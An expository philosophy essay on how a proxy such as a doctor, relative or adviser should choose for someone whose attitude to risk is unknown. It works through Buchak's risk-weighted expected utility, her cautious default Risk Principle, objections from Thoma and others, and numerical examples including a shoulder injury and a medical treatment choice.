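# Choosing for others when their attitude to risk is unknown: the case for the most cautious reasonable choice

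## Risk attitudes and the problem of choosing for someone else

Choosing for others under risk is a problem in both decision theory and ethics. It arises when a proxy, such as a doctor, guardian, financial adviser or AI assistant, has to choose between options with uncertain results for another person, the principal, who will live with the outcome. The proxy needs to know what the principal cares about and how likely each result is. A growing number of decision theorists think this is not enough, because two people can agree on both and still differ over how much risk is worth taking. In 2017 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed that a proxy should follow the principal's attitude to risk if the proxy knows it, and otherwise choose as the most cautious reasonable person would.

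Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives a medical case that shows how such a difference can arise. A patient with a life-threatening condition must choose between two treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. Neither treatment affects the quality of the remaining years, and the patient values each year equally. The expected loss from the second treatment is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, slightly less than two, so a patient who considered only the expected loss would choose it. Another patient might well accept the certain loss of two years to avoid any chance of losing eighteen. Thoma considers both choices rational, and it is hard to say what mistake either patient would be making, since they agree about the odds and about how much a year is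 worth.

### Expected utility and risk-weighted expected utility

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, gives each possible outcome a number, its utility. On the most natural reading, the number measures how much the person values that outcome. The value of an option is then the average of its utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

A rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility. On this view, the patient who prefers to lose two years for certain is mistaken.

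Buchak's alternative is easiest to follow through an example that Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, works out in full. Someone with a dull but stable job, worth 4 units of utility, is thinking of joining a start-up. There is a 0.2 chance that the start-up fails, which would mean scraping by in an unpleasant job (utility 1). There is a 0.5 chance of moderate success, which would pay the bills in return for long and boring hours, just as the present job does (utility 4). Great success has a chance of 0.29 and a utility of 6, and amazing success, with wealth, short days and travel, a chance of 0.01 and a utility of 7. The expected utility of joining is

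(0.2)(1) + (0.5)(4) + (0.29)(6) + (0.01)(7) = 4.01

and the start-up wins by a hundredth of a unit.

The same total comes out if one begins with the worst outcome and climbs. The employee is sure of at least 1. There is a 0.8 chance of doing better than that by at least 3, a 0.3 chance of a further 2, and a 0.01 chance of 1 more on top. Multiplying each improvement by the chance of getting it gives 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01, which is 4.01 again. Seen this way, expected utility theory makes an assumption that is easy to overlook: an improvement with a 30% chance must get exactly 30% of its full weight. Buchak drops the assumption. In risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, each person has a risk function r, and r(p) is the weight that the person gives to an improvement that comes with probability p. With the outcomes in order from worst to best,

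REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here is the start-up for three people who have the same utilities and the same beliefs about the odds, but different risk functions:

| | Size of improvement | Weight if r(p) = p | Weight if r(p) = p² | Weight if r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure or better | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate success or better | 3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
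| Great success or better | 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Amazing success | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| **Value of the start-up** | | **4.01** | **3.10** | **4.88** |

A person with r(p) = p is risk-neutral and maximizes expected utility. A person with r(p) = p² is risk-avoidant because the function is convex. As an improvement becomes less likely, its weight falls faster than its probability, so the stable job, valued at 4, beats the start-up, valued at 3.10. A person with r(p) = √p is risk-inclined because the function is concave, and for them the start-up comfortably beats the stable job.

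Buchak puts few limits on r. An improvement with no chance of happening gets no weight, so r(0) = 0, and a certain one gets full weight, so r(1) = 1. The function also must not fall as p rises, since nobody should prefer a smaller chance of a benefit to a larger chance of the same benefit. The most cautious extreme is maximin, which values a gamble by its worst outcome alone and so would value the start-up at 1. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, takes Buchak's r to be continuous and strictly increasing, which excludes maximin. The reason is that, in means-ends reasoning, a person who wants the outcomes at all must give some weight to improving any possible one of them.

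The economist John Quiggin published the formula in 1982, before Buchak developed her theory, under the name "anticipated utility". He interpreted the weights as expressing optimistic or pessimistic beliefs. Buchak's risk-avoidant employee has instead decided how much the good cases should count relative to the bad ones. He is not a pessimist, because he fully accepts that great success has a 30% chance of happening or being surpassed, and better information about start-ups would not change his mind.

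The same formula applies to the life-years case if lost years count as negative utility. The certain loss is worth −2. The gamble is worth −18 + 18 × r(0.9), because its worst outcome is the loss of eighteen years and the patient has a 0.9 chance of avoiding it. That comes to −1.8 for the risk-neutral patient, −3.42 with r(p) = p² and about −0.92 with r(p) = √p. The two treatments are equally good when r(0.9) is 8/9 (about 0.889), so even a slightly cautious patient, with r(0.9) = 0.88, prefers the certain loss.

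### Other ways to represent caution, and some dissent

A defender of expected utility can describe the cautious patient without a risk function by adjusting the utilities. If losing eighteen years counts as more than ten times as bad as losing two, the certain loss has the higher expected utility. But utility then no longer measures only how much the patient values each outcome, since by hypothesis eighteen years are worth exactly nine times as much as two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the problem with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin-flip between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to give them the same kind of utility function, although only one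 of them cares less for the second cup.

Expected utility theory also can't account for some choices, whatever utilities we assign. In a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The first preference requires 0.1u($5m) + 0.01u($0) to be greater than 0.11u($1m), and the second requires it to be smaller. REU allows both. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², then the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121. The certain $1 million is worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.9901.

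That counts in REU's favour only if the Allais preferences are rational, and some philosophers deny that they are. The preferences violate Independence, the axiom that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z, given the same probability of Z. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, argues that every rational person must satisfy a version of this axiom. The later book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends Independence with money pumps, which are series of trades that a person would accept one by one but that would leave them worse off for certain. Buchak denies that such arguments show that only expected-utility maximizers are rational.

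Even if Gustafsson is right that everyone must maximize expected utility, a proxy still has to decide which attitude to risk to use. The axioms do not fix the shape of anyone's utility function, so two people who value years of life equally may have utility functions that curve to different degrees. A proxy who knows only how they value the years will not know how much each function curves. Thoma makes the same point about theories on which people care about chances or riskiness for their own sake. The question would not arise only if rationality required risk neutrality towards value itself, and the axioms alone do not imply that.

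*Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, by Zhao, argues that all but the extraordinarily risk-averse should maximize expected value in each moral decision. In Zhao's example, ten hikers are trapped in an avalanche, and a rescuer can save four for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all ten. Zhao grants that a cautious but rational person might save the four if the choice stood alone. But nearly everyone would choose the gamble as a policy for a great many such rescues, since over a long series it almost always saves more people. Much of the argument depends on the premise that the best policy for the series should also decide the single choice. A doctor who treats hundreds of patients may find that plausible, but it is harder to see why it should persuade a patient who stands to lose eighteen years, since better outcomes for other patients would not make up that loss to him.

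### Rational and reasonable attitudes

If rationality does leave the attitude to risk open, it permits many attitudes, including some that hardly anyone would defend. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, therefore separates two senses of "rational", which are coherence, the internal consistency that decision theory studies, and reasonableness. A person can coherently prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or coherently believe that a mad scientist is probably controlling that finger. Such people are still unreasonable, because their preferences don't reflect what matters or their beliefs don't fit the evidence.

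Risk attitudes can be unreasonable in the same way. Buchak's example is a woman who always stays at home because driving anywhere carries some risk of an accident. Her preferences may be coherent, but she gives so much weight to the worst case that the many good things she misses barely count, and most people would call that unreasonable.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, illustrates the idea with rough numbers. Success as a musician is worth 10, success as a lawyer 1 and failure at either 0, and law school leads to success 99% of the time. If the chance of making it in music is 10%, either choice is reasonable. If it is 98%, choosing law would be far too timid, and if it is 0.1%, choosing music would be reckless. Someone would need an extraordinary risk function to choose law in the 98% case. Among functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, k would have to be at least about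 227, compared with 2 for the cautious employee above.

Buchak sees a wide range of reasonable attitudes between such extremes, with no sharp boundary. She knows of no argument that everyone must trade off prudence (making sure that the bad cases are not too bad) against venturesomeness (making sure that the good cases are very good) at the same rate. She also offers no formula for which attitudes are reasonable, so one has to judge from cases, as with values and beliefs.

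### Three answers to the proxy's question

Suppose that the patient in Thoma's case is unconscious and his sister has to decide. She knows that he values each year of life the same, and the doctors have told her about the 10% chance. That is all she needs for the simple expected-utility calculation, but she still cannot tell which treatment to choose for him, because his r(0.9) could be above or below 0.889. Even if she knew which, she would have to decide whether to go by his attitude to risk, her own or some other. Thoma distinguishes three main answers.

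On the deferential view, she should use her brother's risk attitude if she knows it. If she does not, she should take reasonable steps to find out and then use her best guess. Defenders of this view usually appeal to his interests and his autonomy. If he has always been cautious, she should accept the loss of two years, even if she would have gambled in his place.

On the permissive view, the person choosing may use any rational attitude to risk, including her own, so she may choose either treatment. The philosopher Luc Bovens defends part of this view, arguing that people may reasonably choose more cautiously for others than those others would choose for themselves.

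The required view sets one attitude to risk for all choices on behalf of others, whatever the proxy or the principal thinks about risk. That attitude might be risk neutrality or something more cautious. Much of health economics already works this way. Economists measure outcomes in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, a scale on which losing two is meant to be exactly twice as bad as losing one. They often derive the scale from questions that involve no risk and then recommend the option with the highest expected total. This procedure applies risk neutrality to every patient, including those who would have chosen the certain loss.

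For people who think only one risk attitude is rational, the permissive view becomes a version of the required view, because the proxy has just one attitude to choose from. They must still decide whether to defer to a principal whose attitude is different. Thoma also allows that the right answer may vary with the kind of proxy. The case for deference seems stronger for someone who stands in for a patient, perhaps with explicit instructions, than for an official whose funding decisions were never the patient's to make.

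Buchak's Risk Principle combines these answers. It requires the proxy to defer to the principal's attitude to risk when that attitude is known, and to adopt the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude when it is not. The restriction to reasonable attitudes matters because, if coherence were the only limit, a proxy acting for a stranger would have to choose like the woman who never leaves her house.

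## An injured acquaintance: the cautious choice and the argument for it

Buchak's case for the Risk Principle begins with an example in which an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is in moderate pain. He has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and the two are equally likely. Heat would relieve a spasm but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would mildly relieve a pulled muscle.

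| | Muscle spasm | Pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Apply heat | relief | intense pain |
| Apply ice | moderate pain | mild pain |

Buchak thinks a person could reasonably choose either treatment for himself. Someone choosing for the acquaintance without knowing how he feels about risk should use ice, whatever she would do with her own shoulder. If she used heat, she would be open to criticism even if the injury turned out to be a spasm, and even if he would have chosen heat himself. Buchak concludes that people treat the cautious choice as a norm. But if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, she should use heat.

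Buchak draws two rules from the case. Under Rule 1, a person who doesn't know how much risk the other would accept should play safe, "within reason". Under Rule 2, a person who does know should "choose for him as he would choose for himself". The Risk Principle combines the two and makes "within reason" more definite. Someone deciding for an individual should treat him as having the "most risk-avoidant attitude within reason", and should use another attitude only if she knows that it is his.

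Buchak acknowledges that this wording leaves several questions open. The proxy might need to know the man's attitude to risk in general, in the relevant domain, or in this particular choice. A man who bets heavily on horses may be timid about his shoulder, so the choice between heat and ice could depend on which attitude counts. Buchak also doesn't settle whether the proxy should defer to an unreasonable attitude, or whether the man's consent matters more than the proxy's knowledge. In 2019 Buchak added hypothetical consent and sufficient evidence as further candidates, without choosing among them.

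The principle rests on a separate test, which we can call the no-fault test. Buchak asks which choices nobody could fault the proxy for making. On this test, the proxy is justified in choosing an option if and only if no reasonable person could reject it as too risky.

### The default as a risk function

Let R be the set of reasonable risk functions. Buchak defines the default risk attitude as

r′(p) = the minimum of r(p) over all r in R

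The default gives an improvement of any given probability the smallest weight that any reasonable person would give it, so it gives the worst part of any gamble as much weight as a reasonable person could. Buchak tentatively assumes that r′ is a convex risk function.

How low r′ goes depends on which attitudes to risk are reasonable. In 2019 Buchak suggested, in what she called a very speculative estimate, that it can be reasonable to give the worse half of the possible outcomes five times the weight of the better half, though that is near the limit. Maximin is beyond the limit because it gives no weight to venturesomeness. In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) used Buchak's figure, with her help, to calculate a value of the risk function. The better half of a gamble gets weight r(0.5) and the worse half gets the remaining 1 − r(0.5). If the worse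 half gets five times the weight of the better half, then r(0.5) = 1/6.

This has a simple consequence for coin tosses. Suppose that the other person could have u for certain, or a fifty-fifty gamble between losing L and gaining G. The gamble is worth

(u − L) + r(0.5)(L + G)

which is greater than u only if r(0.5)(L + G) is greater than L. With r(0.5) = 1/6, that means G must be more than 5L. A proxy may therefore risk a loss of 1 on a coin toss for a stranger only if he stands to gain more than 5. By Buchak's own account, this is far more cautious than most people are.

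Buchak doesn't put numbers on the shoulder case, but suppose relief is worth 12, mild pain 6, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. At even odds, a risk-neutral chooser values heat at 0.5 × 12 = 6 and ice at 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, and prefers heat. Under the default, r(0.5) is 1/6, so heat is worth 12/6 = 2 and ice is worth 4 + 2/6 = 4.33, which makes ice clearly better. Heat is better for anyone whose r(0.5) is above 0.4, and ice for anyone below that. Many reasonable people could be on either side of that threshold, as Buchak's description of the case requires.

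The verdict changes from ice to heat once a spasm is likely enough. To find that threshold, we need the default's value at other probabilities, since the 1/6 fixes it only at a probability of 1/2. A convenient function that passes through that point is r(p) = p^2.585. If q is the chance of a spasm, heat is worth 12 × r(q) and ice is worth 4 + 2 × r(1 − q). The two are equal for a risk-neutral chooser when q is 3/7, or about 43%, and under the default when q is about 66%. Between those figures, the proxy must use ice on a stranger even though a risk-neutral stranger would want heat.

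Buchak says that heat becomes right if a pulled muscle is "incredibly unlikely", but on these numbers it becomes right while there is still a one-in-three chance of intense pain. Someone who thinks that is too great a risk to impose on a stranger must either assign intense pain a lower utility or put the limit of the reasonable lower than Buchak does.

The same function determines what the unconscious patient's sister should choose if she knows nothing about his attitude to risk. It gives r(0.9) = 0.76, well below the 0.889 at which the two treatments are equally good, so she should accept the certain loss of two years. She could take the gamble only if the chance of losing eighteen years fell below about 4.5%. For a risk-neutral patient, the threshold is about 11%.

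### Ice cream and majorities

A proxy often doesn't know the other person's tastes either, and nobody thinks she must then assume the most extreme reasonable taste. In Buchak's example, someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance who may prefer chocolate or vanilla can pick at random or go by her own taste. Even weak evidence is enough to decide, such as a vague memory that he once had vanilla. One might object that she should buy vanilla because people who dislike chocolate dislike it more strongly. Buchak replies that this would make chocolate the risky choice, so the objection itself relies on caution.

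Majority preferences also matter differently when we don't know someone's tastes than when we don't know their attitude to risk. If most people prefer chocolate, that can be a reason to buy chocolate, even if a sizable minority would rather have vanilla. But Buchak denies that the proxy has a strong enough reason to use heat just because most people would take the risk, as long as a sizable minority would refuse.

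Suppose, using the utilities above, that everyone is either risk-neutral or has the default attitude. At even odds, a risk-neutral man values heat at 6 and ice at 5, so he loses 1 by his own valuation if he gets ice. A man with the default attitude loses 2.33 if he gets heat. If the proxy treated attitudes to risk like flavours, and if these units were comparable between people, she could weight each loss by how common that type of man is. She would then use heat whenever more than 70% of people were risk-neutral. On Buchak's view she should still use ice at 75%, because the remaining quarter is surely a sizable minority.

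It is less clear what she should do at 99%. In 2019 Buchak considered whether a proxy should use the average attitude of people in general, or of people of the same age, gender or nationality. She was not sure this was justified, but thought the Risk Principle could accommodate it. If facts about a group are good evidence of what this man would accept, the proxy to that extent knows his attitude and may act on it. If they are poor evidence, the default applies. This keeps the principle consistent, but the answer then depends heavily on what counts as knowing. A proxy with a good survey could be required to use ice under a strict standard of knowledge and permitted to use heat under a looser one, and Buchak doesn't say which standard is right.

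She explains the contrast by saying that no utilities stand out as a default, whereas with risk people default to caution. This describes the practice but doesn't yet justify it. A critic who thinks people are too timid on behalf of others could accept the description and still recommend that they change.

### The argument from complaints

Buchak's justification starts from what the proxy could say to the man afterwards. Suppose she used ice and the injury was a spasm. If he asks why he is still in moderate pain when heat would have relieved it, she can answer that it might have been a pulled muscle, and heat would have caused intense pain. Now suppose she used heat and the muscle was pulled. If he asks why he is in agony when ice would have left him with mild pain, she can answer that it might have been a spasm, and heat would have brought relief. The two answers have the same form, but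 Buchak finds the second irresponsible.

Both answers appeal to an advantage the treatment would have had if the injury had been of the other kind. The size of that advantage matters, and so does the size of the loss he is complaining about. The argument also depends on Buchak's premise that a person who ends up in a relatively bad state is owed a stronger justification than one who ends up in a relatively good state. If so, the proxy should not be risk-neutral, because she would then give a unit lost in the worst case the same weight as a unit lost in the best. She should not use maximin either. A man who ends up fairly well off can still ask why he isn't better off, and a proxy who considered only the worst case would have given his complaint no weight.

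If she knows that he thought relief was worth the risk of intense pain, she can tell him so, and this answer replaces the ordinary ones however things turn out. A man who is willing to take risks needs less justification when they go badly. According to Buchak, nobody could reasonably need more justification than a person with the default attitude. Buchak therefore places the default at the edge of the reasonable range rather than in the middle.

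The further premise looks fairly modest once the utilities are filled in, at least in this case. Heat could leave the man 6 units short of what he might have had (0 instead of 6), and ice could leave him 8 short (4 instead of 12). If every unit of shortfall needed the same justification, ice would be harder to defend at even odds. Ice becomes easier to defend if a unit lost by someone in intense pain needs over a third more justification than a unit lost by someone in moderate pain. Many people would accept that, but a weight of five to one is much larger. The argument from complaints supports giving bad outcomes some extra, finite weight, and the figure of five comes from a separate judgement about how cautious a reasonable person can be.

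The man is already in moderate pain, so ice cannot leave him worse off, but heat can. Someone might therefore choose ice because she thinks it wrong to make a person worse off without his permission, whatever she thinks about weighting bad outcomes in general. To separate the two ideas, suppose he starts in intense pain and the four possible results stay the same. Heat can now only help him or leave him as he is. The default still favours ice by 4.33 to 2, because risk-weighted expected utility ignores how much pain he started in. Anyone who finds ice less clearly right in this version has been relying partly on the idea that harming people is wrong, and for them the original case gives the Risk Principle less support.

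### Why should only the cautious be able to complain?

Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, objects that Buchak relies on an asymmetry without justifying it. Within the reasonable range, people can supposedly fault the proxy for being too bold but not for being too cautious. Yet her cautious choice is worse for people who are more willing to take risks. A man with r(p) = √p, for example, values heat at about 8.5 and ice at about 5.4. If the proxy doesn't know his attitude to risk, it is not obvious why he should have to accept ice so that a more cautious man never has to accept heat.

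Buchak had already conceded part of this in 2019, when she wrote that she did not know why there was an asymmetry, since decision theory doesn't obviously suggest one. She defended it as a fair description of how people choose for others and which complaints they accept. Her example was a carpool driver who discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to take them in that car, but doesn't need anyone's permission to have the belts repaired and arrive late, even if it turns out that all the passengers would rather have gone without seatbelts and been on time.

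The example supports the claim that people ask permission for risks and not for precautions. It is weaker evidence for extra caution, because a short delay matters so little compared with even a small chance of death that a risk-neutral driver would probably fix the seatbelts too. A better test would use a precaution whose burden on the passengers exceeded the expected harm it prevented. People may be much less willing to excuse the driver for imposing that without asking, particularly if it made the passengers miss something important.

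The philosopher Lisa Hecht doubts that the Risk Principle applies generally. As Thoma reports her argument, a proxy may take risks for a vulnerable person if the gamble might lift him above the threshold of a minimally decent life. Suppose that the acquaintance has been in pain for years and can neither work nor sleep, that ice would leave him in that condition, and that only heat might end it. His complaint that the proxy denied him his one chance would be hard to dismiss. Julian Jonker, a philosopher whom Thoma also discusses, argues instead that vulnerability gives a proxy especially strong reasons for caution when she doesn't know the person's attitude to risk. Hecht and Jonker may have different people in mind, since a vulnerable person can have a great deal left to lose or almost nothing.

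Buchak later offered a deeper justification, in an unpublished 2021 manuscript that Thoma describes. Before the proxy acts, one can think of each of the man's possible futures as a possible future self. If the proxy chooses heat, one of these selves gets relief and another is in intense pain. Choosing for him then means dividing benefits fairly among these selves, and fairness requires special concern for the one who would be worst off. Bovens describes caution on behalf of others in a similar way.

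Thoma replies that this argument seems to prove too much. The self in intense pain is just as badly off when the proxy knows that the man likes taking risks, yet under Rule 2 the proxy would use heat in that case. If fairness to that self requires ice when the man's attitude is unknown, a defender of the argument needs to explain why it doesn't also require ice when his attitude is known.

Buchak's 2017 article contains the beginnings of an answer. Buchak describes a person's risk function as, among other things, a measure of justice among his "future possible selves", and holds that he may shift benefits between them as he likes because he will bear any loss himself. Nobody else may do so unless he chooses it. On this view, a proxy who follows his known attitude is carrying out his own division among his selves, and she needs a rule of fairness only when she doesn't know how he would divide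 things. This explains why knowing his attitude could matter, but a critic can still ask why the fair division should be the most cautious reasonable one, given that only one of the selves will ever exist and that a gain for the luckier self would be a gain for the same man.

By July 2026 Buchak stated the problem much as Thoma had. In the abstract of the *Jack Smart Lecture* at the Australian National University, she wrote that the principle "lacks justification and contains a puzzling asymmetry". She asked why it is wrong to expose someone to a risk without consent but permissible to deny them the chance of an equally large benefit. Her answer is that both the principle and the asymmetry make sense if choosing for another person is connected to distributing benefits among people. In a conference talk earlier that month, Buchak (2026) presented this connection as a schema that can be filled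 in several ways and covers both known and unknown attitudes to risk.

The reasoning here may be circular. Buchak's 2017 article uses the Risk Principle to support a theory of justice between people, and Thoma points out that the argument from future selves seems to beg the question in that setting. Buchak replied in 2026 that the two sets of principles support each other. That can be legitimate if each has some appeal of its own, as the shoulder case and the thought that worse-off people have stronger claims arguably do, but it will not persuade a reader who rejects both.

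### Does the formula match the test?

One can accept the argument from complaints and still question whether the formula for r′ captures it. The no-fault test concerns which options a reasonable person would reject as too risky. The formula instead builds a risk function by taking the lowest reasonable weight at each probability separately.

When one option is a sure thing, choosing by the default never means taking a gamble that a reasonable person would refuse. Because r′ is a minimum, r(p) ≥ r′(p) for every reasonable r and every p. In the formula for REU, these weights multiply improvements, none of which is negative, so a gamble is worth at least as much under r as under r′. The sure thing has the same value, c, for everyone. So if the gamble is worth more than c under the default, it is worth more than c to every reasonable person.

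The guarantee fails when both options are gambles. Suppose one option gives a 50% chance of 12 and the other a 90% chance of 3, and each gives 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the default has r′(0.5) = 1/6 and r′(0.9) = 0.5, while another reasonable person has r(0.5) = 1/6 and r(0.9) = 0.8. Convex functions can pass through either pair of points.

| | Value of a 50% chance of 12 | Value of a 90% chance of 3 |
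|---|---|---|
| Default r′ | 2 | 1.5 |
| The other reasonable person | 2 | 2.4 |

Under the default, the proxy chooses the 50% chance of 12. The other person would have preferred the 90% chance of 3, and could complain that she gave him a 50% risk of getting nothing when he could have had a 10% risk. The default leads to the bolder choice because it is so cautious about the worst tenth of cases that a 10% risk of nothing halves the value of the safer gamble.

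This cannot happen if reasonable attitudes can be ranked from least to most cautious. If every reasonable function had the form pᵏ, for instance, the person with the highest k would be the most cautious in any choice of this kind, where one gamble has a higher chance of both a poor result and a very good one. But nothing in Buchak's account of reasonableness suggests that attitudes can be ranked this way. One reasonable person may dread the worst few cases, while another doesn't mind them much but gives almost no weight to small chances of a very good result.

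The assumption that r′ is convex also fails when attitudes cross in this way. Suppose one person has r(p) = p² and another, who ignores any improvement with a chance of 20% or less, has r(p) = max(0, (p − 0.2)/0.8). Both functions are convex, and they cross at p = 0.25. Because r′ follows whichever function is lower, it switches there from the second function to p². The slope of a convex function never falls, but the slope of r′ falls from 1.25 to 0.5 at that point.

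Because of the kink, a proxy can be required to choose the riskier of two gambles even though neither person prefers it. Gamble A is a 25% chance of 200. Gamble B is a 20% chance of 200 and a 10% chance of 100. Both have an expected value of 50, but B is less spread out. The person with r(p) = p² values A at 12.5 and B at 13. The other person values both gambles at 12.5. Under the default, A is worth 12.5 and B only 9, so a proxy for either person would have to choose A.

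The default can also be more cautious than anyone. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of giving nothing, a 30% chance of giving 4 and a 20% chance of giving 14. It is worth 1.4 to the first person and 1.5 to the second, but only 1 under the default. If the alternative were 1.2 for certain, both people would take the gamble, but the proxy would have to refuse it.

These examples count against the formula more than the idea behind it. The Risk Principle refers to the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude, but when reasonable functions cross, there may be no such attitude, only a composite that no reasonable person has. A defender could drop the formula and apply the no-fault test directly to the options, which would favour the 90% chance of 3 in the first example. But the defender would then need a way to decide which of two gambles is riskier, and there may be no agreed answer when neither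 is a more spread-out version of the other.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

Because the default is a minimum, it depends entirely on the edge of the reasonable range, where judgements about reasonableness are least certain. The next table shows what the proxy should do if the limit is not five to one. The last column uses the same utilities for the shoulder case as before and assumes risk functions of the form pᵏ.

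| Most weight a reasonable person gives the worse half, relative to the better half | r′(0.5) | Gain needed to justify risking a loss of 1 at even odds | Chance of a spasm above which heat is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (risk-neutral) | 1/2 | more than 1 | 43% |
| 2 to 1 | 1/3 | more than 2 | 54% |
| 3 to 1 | 1/4 | more than 3 | 60% |
| 5 to 1 | 1/6 | more than 5 | 66% |
| 10 to 1 | 1/11 | more than 10 | 73% |

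The exact limit matters fairly little in the shoulder case. Moving it from 3:1 to 10:1 raises the threshold for heat by only 13 percentage points. For coin tosses, the same change more than triples the gain the proxy must be able to offer, so a cautious investment adviser could forgo much more on a client's behalf.

The main support for five to one comes from outside the study of risk. Buchak notes that the ratio roughly matches a 1993 finding by Eric Nord, whose subjects evaluated ways of distributing health benefits. They counted the interests of the worst-off about five times as much as those of the best-off, though most were not nearly so cautious about risks to themselves. The finding is therefore relevant to reasonable attitudes to risk only if fairness between people is connected to caution on behalf of one person, as Buchak's recent work tries to show.

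Buchak also allows for less demanding defaults. One could argue that a proxy should be risk-avoidant but less cautious than the most cautious reasonable attitude, or that she should use the typical or median attitude in her society. The typical attitude would differ from Buchak's default in more than its degree of caution, because people in experiments tend to give extra weight to the very best outcomes as well as the very worst. A proxy who copied them might buy a stranger a lottery ticket as well as insurance.

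Someone has to choose the number. If each proxy judges what is reasonable, a timid one may settle on ten to one and a bold one on two to one. Each would then be acting on something close to her own attitude, which the Risk Principle was supposed to set aside. A survey of actual attitudes wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because it would include people like the woman who never leaves her house, and someone would have to decide which answers to exclude. Excluding the most cautious 5% would be simple, but it would make reasonableness depend on how many people share an attitude, and Buchak denies that a majority can settle what risks a proxy may take. A professional body or regulator could set a figure so that proxies acted consistently, but a man in intense pain could still ask why that figure was right for him.

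## A doctor and a patient: deference and paternalism

In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) imagines a doctor who cannot tell which of two conditions a patient has. Examplitis is mostly harmless and causes no symptoms, while caseopathy is severe and disabling. The only treatment cures caseopathy, does nothing for examplitis, and gives everyone who takes it unpleasant side effects. Makins asks whose attitude to risk should decide whether the patient gets the treatment.

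| | Examplitis | Caseopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Give the treatment | side effects, no symptoms | side effects, no symptoms |
| Withhold it | no side effects, no symptoms | severe symptoms |

Treating is the safe option because it leads to the same middling result either way, while withholding treatment leads to either the best outcome or the worst.

Makins gives no numbers, but suppose the best outcome is worth 10, side effects without symptoms 8, and disability 0. If q is the chance that the patient has examplitis, withholding treatment is worth 10 × r(q), so treatment is better when r(q) is below 0.8. For four patients with these utilities, the next table shows how likely caseopathy must be before each would want treatment, and how much each thinks withholding it is worth when that chance is 15%.

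| Patient | Risk function | Treatment is better above | Value of withholding at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-inclined | √p | 36% | 9.2 |
| Risk-neutral | p | 20% | 8.5 |
| Risk-avoidant | p² | 11% | 7.2 |
| Default attitude, at five to one | p^2.585 | 8% | 6.6 |

Treatment is worth 8 to all of them, so at 15% the first two would decline it and the other two would accept it. A doctor following the Risk Principle would give the treatment to a stranger.

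In the shoulder case, the cautious option couldn't make the man worse off, so a rule against doing harm could also support it. Here the cautious option is to treat, which makes most patients worse off, since 85 in every 100 would suffer side effects with nothing to cure. Anyone who still thinks the doctor should treat a stranger can't be relying on that rule, so this case is better evidence for the cautious default. It also shows that a cautious default can lead to more medical treatment.

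### The arguments for following the patient

Few people now dispute that the patient's own values should determine how good or bad the outcomes are. If the side effects include a trembling hand, a violinist may rate them far below 8, and the doctor should use that rating. Makins calls this the deference principle and gives two arguments for it.

One reason to defer to a patient is that people have a right to decide for themselves wherever they can. A doctor who has to decide for a patient can still respect that right by choosing, as nearly as she can, what he would have chosen. Makins thinks this is why advance directives, in which people record their wishes in case they lose the capacity to decide, carry legal weight even when the wishes seem unwise.

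Makins's other argument appeals to beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being. On what he calls the constitutive view, well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied. On the evidential view, well-being may be something else, but a person's preferences are good evidence of it because people are usually the best judges of what makes them better or worse off.

Makins extends both arguments to risk. The doctor can't reproduce the patient's decision from the patient's values alone, since the four patients in the table have the same values but would decide differently. And if a patient prefers the less risky option, Makins sees no reason to give that preference less weight than a preference for one outcome over another.

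This extension weakens the evidential argument more than the argument from autonomy. A patient knows a great deal about how disability would affect his life, and the doctor uses that knowledge when she asks him to rate the outcomes. But she learns nothing more from his attitude to risk about how good any outcome would be for him, and he has no special insight into the odds. His caution is therefore not evidence that treatment is good for him, unless a gamble can be good or bad for someone apart from how it turns out.

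### Attitudes that the patient regrets

In Buchak's theory, a risk function describes how a person goes about getting what he wants. It is neither a belief about how the world is nor a desire about how it should be. Makins sees that this could undermine his case. Some people decide quickly and others agonize, and nobody expects a doctor to agonize on behalf of a patient who would have. If the patient's caution is a habit of the same kind, the doctor has no obvious reason to copy it.

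Some patients also dislike their own attitudes to risk. Makins imagines one who always plays safe with his health and wishes he didn't, because he never takes the risks that some benefits require. Another habitually gambles, including with his health, and thinks himself foolhardy. It would be strange for a doctor to try to respect these men by basing their treatment on the attitude each regrets.

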